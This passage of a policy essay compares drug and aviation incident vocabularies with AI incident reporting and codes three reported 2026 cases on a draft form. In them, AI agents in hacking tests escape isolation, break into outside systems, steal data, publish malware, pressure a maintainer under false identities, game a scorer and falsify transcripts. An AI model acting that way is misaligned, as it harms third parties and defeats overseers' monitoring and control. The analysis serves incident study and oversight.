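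Beesetty's results also strongly support allowing several codes per failure. About half of the failures had evidence for more than one category, but the program kept only the first match. The share of failures under the dropped-detail category ranged from 26% to 76% depending on the order in which the program tested the categories, even though the solvers' answers were identical each time. A developer could therefore make one kind of misbehavior look rare by testing for it last.

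Human checks remain necessary, and they should be independent of the machine, because a reviewer who sees a plausible label first may accept it. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) does this well. It reports agreement between a person and a language model, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.81 on two sets of failures, but doesn't present this as agreement between people. To measure that, a second person coded a sample without seeing the earlier labels or the model's output.

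### Who can change the categories

The AI schemes are furthest behind in maintenance. MedDRA users can request a new term and see the reasons for a refusal, whereas a developer that finds a behavior missing from MAST can write to the researchers or add a category itself. Adding a category is technically easy, and in AgentRx it takes a few new checklist questions and a change to the machine coder's prompt.

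That ease is also a risk, because any group can quickly make its own version. *Repair or Resample?* cut MAST's 14 modes to four for a good reason, to get categories that pointed to repairs, but its totals can't be compared directly with those of groups that use all 14. If ten developers each adapted MAST to their own products, they could be unable to pool their reports even though they all called their taxonomy MAST.

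## How ICH and ICAO got their vocabularies adopted

Drug companies had a similar problem until the late 1990s. Most organizations in Europe coded reactions with WHO-ART, a World Health Organization list, and diseases with ICD-9, an international classification. American organizations usually combined COSTART with their own edition of ICD-9, and Japan had its own versions, J-ART and MEDIS. Many organizations altered these lists, and according to ICH, those with enough resources wrote their own.

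A single company might also code a rash in ICD terms during a trial and in COSTART terms once the drug was on sale, which made the two sets of reports hard to compare. Companies that sold drugs in several regions had to convert their data for each regulator, which took time and could distort the meaning.

### From a British terminology to an international one

In October 1994, ICH took on two related projects, a common medical terminology and standards for sending regulatory data electronically. The expert group on terminology brought together regulators and industry from Europe, Japan and the United States, with the World Health Organization as an observer. Its task included agreeing on the terminology's content and how to maintain it.

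The group saved time by adopting a terminology that a working party had developed from the one used by the British drug regulator. ICH approved version 2.0 in July 1997, and the first release came out in March 1999, almost four and a half years after the project began. *The medical dictionary for regulatory activities (MedDRA)* (Brown, Wood and Wood, 1999) describes a vocabulary for use both before and after a drug goes on sale, so the same term could be used for a reaction from the first trial onward.

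ICH chose the maintainer, the MSSO, by open tender. The American company TRW won the contract, and the cost to industry was one consideration, according to FDA's *Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2003). Companies pay fees based on their turnover, while regulators, academics and healthcare providers pay nothing, as O'Hare and colleagues explain. Sharma's *Introduction to MedDRA* (2021) lists free training, a help desk and up to 100 change requests a month among the benefits for subscribers. An ICH committee that includes regulators sets the fees and oversees the maintainer.

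Fees fell as more organizations joined. After a reduction for 2017, ICH announced another and explained that more than 5,000 subscribers could now share the costs, according to RAPS's *ICH Updates on MedDRA, New Members and Guidelines*. By December 2020 there were 6,800 subscribers in 127 countries. LIMSWiki gives a later but undated figure of nearly 7,500.

### What it cost companies to switch

In March 2003, the FDA proposed requiring companies to code reactions to marketed drugs with MedDRA's Preferred Terms. It argued that without a rule, companies had little reason to invest in a common vocabulary, even though most people recognized the benefits. A company that switched alone would pay for new software and training, but its reports would be comparable with other companies' reports only if they switched too. A few companies had already moved voluntarily, without knowing whether they would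 gain from it.

The FDA's contractor estimated the costs by visiting three drug companies and interviewing several more by telephone. The figures are rough because the sample was so small.

| Item | Estimated cost to industry |
|---|---|
| Training | $46.0 million once |
| Converting old safety data | $31.9 million once |
| Software that assigns codes | $20.5 million once |
| Planning, computer systems and new procedures | $45.8 million once |
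| MedDRA subscriptions | $6.6 million a year |
| Installing new versions | $6.9 million a year |
| Keeping older dictionaries in use | $15.0 million a year |

The subscription was the most visible cost, but also the smallest. Some companies might not want to recode trials near completion or products near the end of their sales life, and keeping the old dictionaries for these would cost more than twice as much as the subscription.

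The proposal didn't require companies to convert old data, but the contractor expected three quarters of them to convert at least some of it. A very large drug company might pay $275,000 to convert about 250,000 terms, or $1.10 each. New coders would also need several months of practice. The FDA planned to grant waivers to small companies for which MedDRA was too expensive, and perhaps to a large company with only one product and a few reports a year.

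ICH made it easier to switch to MedDRA by listing codes from the older vocabularies beside the matching MedDRA terms, though a term could fall under a different Preferred Term than before. The maintainers removed the old codes in version 15.0 (2012), when most organizations had converted their data, so the transition took up to 13 years.

### Who required MedDRA

By 2009, the European Union and Japan required MedDRA for several kinds of regulatory reports. According to the Danish Medicines Agency, MedDRA is the vocabulary for reports to EudraVigilance, the European safety database.

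In the United States, the FDA had used MedDRA in its own adverse event database since the late 1990s, and it announced in October 2000 that it would seek to require companies to use it too, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Proposed Rule Will Require MedDRA for Postmarketing AE Reporting*. It formally proposed the requirement in 2003. FDA's *Postmarketing Safety Reports for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2014) made electronic reporting compulsory, in a format the agency could process. But in August 2021, Sharma's slides still described the MedDRA requirement as anticipated and "not yet CFR," meaning not yet in the Code of Federal Regulations.

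Data from drug trials came under a separate requirement. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2014, and MedDRA became mandatory two years later, according to FDAnews' *Current Version of MedDRA Recommended for Electronic Submissions* (2017). Applicants could still use certain older versions for studies that started by March 15, 2019. O'Hare and colleagues write that the FDA and its European counterpart "mandate" MedDRA for reporting adverse events. That is accurate for American trial data, but it leaves out the long period when the FDA used the dictionary for reports on marketed drugs without a binding rule.

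American companies adopted MedDRA even though US law didn't require it. Those that also sold drugs in Europe or Japan needed it there, and coding every report again in COSTART would have wasted money. The E2B(R3) form gives companies another reason to use MedDRA, because it has a field for the MedDRA code. So a vocabulary can become standard in a country before the law there requires it, if other large markets require it.

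### The reports that states owe ICAO

ADREP spread through governments rather than companies. Under Annex 13, a state that investigates an accident to an aircraft of more than 2,250 kilograms must send ICAO a preliminary report, normally within 30 days, and a data report after the investigation. The threshold for incidents is 5,700 kilograms, and a state must report only those it has investigated. The DA-40 in the French accident described earlier was well below both limits.

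The thresholds keep the work manageable for small authorities, but ICAO cannot fine a state that doesn't report. IATA found that states had published final reports on only 57% of the accidents from 2018 to 2023, which suggests that a treaty obligation alone leaves large gaps. The figure is only indirect evidence about ADREP, because publishing a report and sending ICAO coded data are separate duties.

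Software helped spread ICAO's ADREP vocabulary more than the treaty did. The European Commission's research center developed the ECCAIRS database software and supplied it free to aviation authorities. Its menus already contained the ADREP codes, so for an authority that installed it, using the common vocabulary was easier than inventing another. ICAO later adopted ECCAIRS too. EASA now publishes the taxonomy in an online browser, and aviationreporting.eu encourages organizations to use its attributes and values in their own safety systems.

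EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, extended the reporting duty to individuals and companies. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and other staff must report listed occurrences within 72 hours, and their organization then has another 72 hours to notify the authority. The regulation also requires databases to be compatible with ECCAIRS and ADREP. The codes are not part of the regulation, so experts can revise them without new legislation.

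### Protection for people who report

Pilots who report their own mistakes supply evidence against themselves. Regulation 376/2014 therefore prohibits employers from punishing staff on the basis of their reports, and EU states generally may not prosecute unintentional violations that they learn about only from a report. These protections don't cover willful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk.

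In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to fine them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed reporting in nine industries and found that few systems combine learning from incidents with punishing those responsible. The two aims require different designs because people volunteer less information to an agency that may penalize them. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of aviation workers.

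Reporting can become nearly complete under such arrangements. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At least ten other systems supplement the main one. Bird strikes are an easy case, though, because they often leave physical evidence and are seldom anyone's fault. Crews have more reason not to report their own mistakes, such as nearly landing on the wrong runway.

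### AI laws that require reports

In both fields, an authority could insist on a common format, and the people filing reports had reasons to want one. Each vocabulary had a maintainer with steady funding, and the authorities got the dictionary or software free. Drug companies could also carry over their old data. Authorities can now demand reports about AI, but most of the other conditions are weak or missing.

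In July 2025, Wei and Heim found only two jurisdictions that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, China and the European Union, and China's rule required companies to report illegal content. California's SB 53 has since taken effect. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which also gives the Act's reporting deadline. The table's other details come from Sidhu and colleagues.

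| Law | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents," including one kind that requires no harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents, under California's definition | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incidents," which require actual harm | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

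Suppose a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring during ordinary use, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but someone stops it before it does any harm. The developer would have to report this within 15 days in California and, from January, within 72 hours in New York, but would not have to report it under Article 73.

New York at first planned its own definition, based on death or serious injury to at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage. Adopting California's was a step toward a common system, because a developer can now decide once whether an event qualifies in both states. But the definition doesn't give developers standard terms for describing the event. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, so one company could write "evaded monitoring" and another "deceptive behavior"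 about identical conduct. If California added a list of codes to its form, New York would have good reason to copy that too.

The high threshold is a bigger obstacle. Very few of the 698 incidents that CLTR found on X would qualify under any of these laws. Drug companies handled so many reports that coding them in several vocabularies was expensive, but a developer that files two critical incident reports a year can easily write them in two formats, so it has little reason to ask for a common one.

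The European Commission is probably in the best position to impose a vocabulary, since EU aviation law already refers to one. The Commission's draft template for high-risk AI systems includes the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive cause for a final report. This makes sense when nobody has investigated yet, but someone will have to code the answers before anyone can count them. The template also has a field for an incident's end date, but it's unclear whether this means the end of the harm or the date of the repair. The Commission could add standard terms for what the system did and define the dates. Even then, the reports would leave out misbehavior that caused no harm.

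### Standards without a regulator behind them

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a common reporting framework for AI incidents with 29 criteria. It records whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and has categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error. These are more useful for pooling reports than the Commission's open questions, but the categories Sidhu and colleagues cite mainly describe what people did. They wouldn't distinguish a model that disabled its monitor from one that falsely claimed to have finished its work. The OECD also can't require companies to fill in the form.

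According to McGregor, the framework led to work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards organization for telecommunications and related technology, and at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Their standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. This route worked in drug safety, where E2B(R3) is built on an ISO standard that regulators then made compulsory, but the FDA's requirement came 13 years after ICH published E2B(R3). An AI standard could follow the same path if the Commission or an American state cited it.

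H.R. 9333, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "failure," "hazard" and "safety incident" and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over the terms and thresholds. If the bill passed, it could at least give the states common definitions, though these broad terms would still be much less specific than a coding dictionary.

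The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, promises shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call can't impose a vocabulary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, and companies that exchange alerts need to understand one another's descriptions. These companies could test a short list of terms on their alerts before any regulator adopted it.

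### Lawsuits and the missing maintainer

Aviation's protections cover individuals, but McGregor says the main obstacle in AI is companies' fear of lawsuits. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Companies that watched that trial may well be reluctant to file incidents under a heading such as "harm."

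A neutral vocabulary would help a little. A company that writes "unfinished work reported as finished" records what happened without conceding that its product was defective. But a court could still order the company to hand over the report. A better solution would be to keep the systems separate, as Wei and Heim advise. Companies would have to report serious incidents to a regulator, while reports of lesser ones would go to a body that can't impose penalties. Legislators would have to decide how far the reports of lesser incidents could be used in lawsuits, since too much protection would let companies hide evidence that injured people need.

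McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they have long collected software vulnerabilities and companies object less. This is politically realistic, but it is a poor starting point for a vocabulary of spontaneous misbehavior, since security categories usually assume an attacker. If those categories came first, a coding agent's deletion of a database without outside interference might be filed under "other" or wrongly recorded as a breach. McGregor's request that governments label such collections as security data would reduce the confusion, but it wouldn't supply terms for spontaneous misbehavior.

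AI vocabularies also lack a funded maintainer like the MSSO. Fees based on revenue could pay for one. The main difficulty is that a few developers would probably provide most of the money, whereas thousands of organizations share MedDRA's costs. A large contributor might press the maintainer to drop an embarrassing term. Charging the many companies that build products on AI models would spread the cost. A committee that includes regulators, like ICH's, should control the budget and publish the reasons for refusing a term.

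Software and old data are smaller problems. A language model can suggest codes and convert old records, although people would have to check samples of its work. The collections are also small. Recoding the roughly 2,150 records in CLTR's observatory and the Agent Incident Registry would cost about $118,000 at fifty times the drug industry's price of $1.10 per term.

### Whether to standardize now

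Converting to a common vocabulary is still easy, which is a good reason to start soon. ICH began only after companies and regulators had recorded years of data using incompatible lists of terms, and the transition continued for many years after the dictionary was developed. AI developers are now designing their reporting systems for the new state laws. If each builds its own categories into its software and trains its staff to use them, a common vocabulary will be harder to introduce in 2030 than in 2027. The FDA's argument from 2003 also applies, since no developer gains much by adopting shared terms before its competitors do.

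Waiting to adopt shared categories is a bigger problem for AI than it was for ICH, because AI models change much faster than medicines. If developers keep separate categories for five years, the only way to tell whether the models of 2031 misbehave less than those of 2026 will be to go back to whatever logs still exist.

The opposing argument is that the field doesn't yet know which categories it needs. ICH started from terminologies that coders had already used on real reports, and still took more than four years to produce a first release. The AI taxonomies are much younger, and MAST's categories have already changed between versions. Early choices also tend to last, because changing a vocabulary's upper levels alters old totals. A poor set of top-level AI categories could become as fixed as MedDRA's classes. People would then count what the categories made easy to count, and companies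 might train and test their models against those counts while a newer kind of misbehavior went unnoticed.

This is a strong objection to writing detailed categories into law, because a legislature that defined "deceptive behavior" in 2027 might not revisit the definition for years. It is a much weaker objection to a standard form. Researchers will need to know which model was involved, in which session, what it did and what its instructions were, whatever they later learn about deception. Regulators could require those fields now, along with the reporter's own words, and postpone compulsory codes.

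The codes could begin as a short provisional list, with version numbers and a date for the first full revision. Developers would use the list to code the same test reports for a year, and the maintainer would publish how often their coders agreed. The maintainer would then rewrite or drop terms that coders couldn't apply consistently before any regulator made the list compulsory. The law would refer to the maintained list by name, as Regulation 376/2014 does with ADREP, without including the terms themselves.

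## Three AI incidents of 2026 entered on one draft form

Between July 21 and August 4, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models had acted on real computer systems without authorization. The models were taking tests of hacking skill, so these cases barely count as spontaneous misbehavior, but nobody had asked them to attack outsiders. The three disclosures are a good trial for a common form because each organization chose its own format and few other AI incidents have so much published detail.

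### What the organizations disclosed

In July, models that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a very difficult hacking benchmark, escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and one another. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and took some private data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on July 21. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identified an unreleased research model as the main driver. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, also investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack.

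Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how three Claude models gained access to the systems of three organizations during tests built by Irregular, a partner company. Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

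AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents targeted real people and organizations. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so these agents had not escaped their test environment.

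### The draft form, filled in

The twelve-field form below is an illustration, not an existing standard. It combines elements of the drug and aviation forms with the draft categories and severity classes for AI. "Stated" means that the organization gives the information, "inferable" means that a coder can work it out, and "absent" means that neither is true. The entries use the organizations' public posts, not their longer technical reports.

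Each column covers one occurrence, which for Anthropic is the Mythos 5 package and for AISI the attempt on the open-source project.

| Field | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: malicious package | AISI: open-source project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporter and type | Stated: OpenAI, developer and tester | Stated: Anthropic, developer and tester | Stated: AISI, outside tester |
| 2. Model version and configuration | Stated: GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model, with reduced safeguards. Absent: exact builds | Stated: Mythos 5, without the usual cyber safeguards. Absent: exact build | Stated: Mythos 5, with internet access and without cyber classifiers. Absent: exact build |
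| 3. Verbatim account | Stated: "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet" | Stated: "went to extensive lengths to upload a malicious package" | Stated: "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" |
| 4. Events in order, and rule broken | Stated: contacted other agents; left the test environment; entered Hugging Face; took private data. Rule: isolation | Stated: reached the internet; published package; took credentials; entered database. Inferable: rule against attacking outsiders | Stated: submitted malicious code; pressed maintainer under false identities; edited earlier activity when challenged. Inferable: rule against targeting outsiders |
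| 5. Top-level class | Inferable: Acted outside granted permission; Gamed the task; Other (pooled work with agents) | Inferable: Acted outside granted permission | Inferable: Acted outside granted permission; Targeted a person |
| 6. Severity | Inferable: at least a serious incident | Inferable: at least a serious incident | Inferable: serious incident |
| 7. Harm realized | Stated: yes | Stated: yes | Stated: none found |
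| 8. Components and suspected roles | Stated: components. Inferable: model and other agents' messages, interacting; unsolved tasks, suspect; production safeguards, not administered | Stated: components. Inferable: model and prompt, interacting; internet connection, enabling; production safeguards, not administered | Stated: components. Inferable: model, suspect; internet access, enabling; classifiers and live monitoring, not administered |
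| 9. Inferred intent, evidence, confidence | Stated: to cheat on the test, from written reasoning. Inferable: high confidence | Stated: to finish the exercise, from reasoning and reruns. Inferable: low confidence about what it believed | Stated: to finish the task; unclear whether it knew the targets were real. Inferable: low confidence about what it believed |
| 10. Detection | Stated: Hugging Face's defenses, then OpenAI's monitoring | Stated: search of old transcripts | Stated: general security monitoring |
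| 11. Runs examined | Absent | Stated: 141,006, later about 481 million | Stated: 122 |
| 12. Follow-up version | Inferable: version 4, August 26. Absent: shared case number | Inferable: version 3, September 9. Absent: shared case number | Inferable: version 1, August 4. Absent: shared case number |

### What an analyst could compare

The detection field is one of the most informative. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, three days before OpenAI's alert. The organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. One of Anthropic's four intrusions dated from January and came to light only in August, whereas AISI's alert came three days after the activity began.

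OpenAI and Anthropic also tested whether their newer monitors would have caught the incidents. OpenAI found that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic found that a similar monitor, used to review transcripts afterwards, would have missed the malicious package because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated, but its live blocking monitors caught such behavior reliably. A later version of the form should record these tests, since they show which kinds of monitoring could fail again.

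The components field reads "not administered" in all three columns because each test ran without safeguards that released models have. OpenAI has the best evidence that this mattered. In its later tests, using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The tasks probably contributed too. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

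Model names are hard to compare because the same model can have several. OpenAI called the main model a "pre-release model" on July 21 and an "internal-only research prototype" a week later. In August, OpenAI called it IM1 in its post and METR called it HPIM in its report. A coder who treated each name as a separate model could enter the same one four times. Greenblatt (2026), a member of the investigation team, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, so listing only the public model on the form would attribute most of the activity to the wrong model.

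### Numbers with different denominators

Two columns have an entry in the field for runs examined. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic initially found six affected runs among 141,006, a rate about 1,900 times lower. The rates aren't comparable because AISI ran one hard challenge with open internet access, while Anthropic searched a much broader set of runs.

OpenAI's posts don't give the total number of agents. METR and Redwood analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, but these came from agents that had used the message board, so we can't use them to estimate how common the behavior was overall. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them.

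AISI reported unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left online, so unsanctioned actions in one run could have led to more in several others.

The word "action" has no shared meaning either. Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions by the intruding agents, while AISI cataloged 19. AISI was counting distinct kinds of overreach and Hugging Face was probably counting individual steps, so the form would be better without a "number of actions" field.

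People also introduce errors when they retell a disclosure. AISI dates the behavior from July 25, but the AI Incident Database dates it from July 26. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, attributes 15 of 17 actions to Mythos 5, while AISI attributes 17 of 19 to it, perhaps because IST mistook Mythos 5's count for the total. Anyone can correct these small errors if the original account stays in the record.

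### Where two careful coders could disagree

Coders would have to agree on how many cases there are before filling in the form. The Hugging Face attack could count as one occurrence or 700 sessions. Anthropic's disclosures now cover four intrusions in seven runs, and AISI's could count as one line of activity, 10 runs or 19 actions. Using aviation's single file per occurrence and listing the sessions inside it would preserve both counts.

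In two of the columns, it is uncertain which rule was broken. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, and it had given them internet access. Anthropic's prompts described a simulation but never stated which systems were in scope. One coder might decide that a model needs no explicit instruction to leave strangers alone, while another might enter "Undetermined." The first reading is better because we would expect a human tester to know to leave strangers alone, but the form should show that the coder supplied the rule.

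The choice of top-level class depends partly on which documents the coder has read. OpenAI's July statement doesn't mention agents tampering with records of their own work. METR reports that agents tried to alter or falsify their transcripts, with some success in about 7% of those it examined, though all the examples it saw were small. That evidence would add "Interfered with monitoring" to the first column. AISI's agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. Some coders would file that under the same category, while others would reserve the category for logs and monitors that the testers control.

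The draft list also lacks a category for agents that pool their work without permission. OpenAI's agents did this on a large scale, and one of AISI's agents left public offers to collaborate with others on the same challenge. So did the agents on the German wiki. Three cases from separate settings justify moving this behavior from "Other" to its own category.

The severity rating can change as more facts come out. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. A coder would have entered "serious incident" then. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. If the company couldn't restore the records, the rating would change to "accident."

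AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect in the real world. Because there is no published threshold for harm, a coder could defensibly count the maintainer's wasted time and the pressure from false identities as harm, or decide that they were too minor to count.

### Intent, before and after an investigation

Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been told they had no internet access and Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

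Anthropic's researchers had meanwhile run something close to a drug rechallenge. They restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the conduct to biased reasoning and recklessness. That entry is much better supported than the one from July, although it still doesn't establish what the model believed.

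An internal research model stopped its attack after it identified its target as real, and in July Anthropic presented this as the behavior it most wanted to see. But the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Published accounts of the Hugging Face incident differ on the motive. OpenAI's first statement describes models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing answers. One coder might therefore enter "to obtain answers" and another "to deceive the scorer," but both would record the same events and the same class, "Gamed the task."

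### The same incidents on IST's warning scale

Two days after AISI published its report, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed all three disclosures at Level 2 of a scale for the risk of losing control of AI. The scale comes from IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which also defines seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behavior, unauthorized resource acquisition, goal misgeneralization, and model and behavior drift. Goal misgeneralization means competently pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work in training.

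IST found unauthorized resource acquisition in all three disclosures. It added goal misgeneralization for OpenAI's models, and deception and manipulation for AISI's most serious case. It assigned Level 2 because the behavior reached real systems and converged on one indicator, but the definitions allow other answers.

| Level | Shortened definition from IST | Argument for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
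| 0 | Normal operation | None |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled evaluations | All the models were taking tests |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on one indicator | A few runs reached real systems |
| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern | Three organizations disclosed similar conduct within two weeks |
| 4 | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm | AISI's case has three indicators, and models took data from Hugging Face |
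| 5 | Control fundamentally broken, with harm at scale | None |

Level 2 is a reasonable choice because the incidents spread beyond the laboratory but were not widespread. But a coder who thought meeting any one of the Level 4 conditions was enough would choose Level 4, and one who went by where the models were running would choose Level 1. IST could remove much of this doubt by stating whether a case must meet every condition and whether an attack on a real company during a test counts as a production incident.

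The indicators also mix acts with explanations. Investigators can confirm from a log that a model entered a system without permission, but goal misgeneralization is a theory about what the model learned in training. IST relied on OpenAI's early description of a "hyperfocused" model, almost three weeks before OpenAI and METR published their fuller accounts. IST also lists scheming among the behaviors that justify Level 2, but doesn't assign it to any of the three incidents.

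For a minister or a company's board, the single level has an advantage over twelve fields because it shows that conduct once seen only in research has begun to affect outsiders but is still uncommon. It describes the overall situation, and IST can raise or lower it as new incidents come in.

An engineer deciding what to fix would learn very little from the Level 2 rating. It covers 700 agents working together as well as a single model working alone, and stolen data as well as an attempt that a volunteer stopped. It doesn't show that the affected companies missed Anthropic's intrusions, or that Anthropic later changed its explanation.
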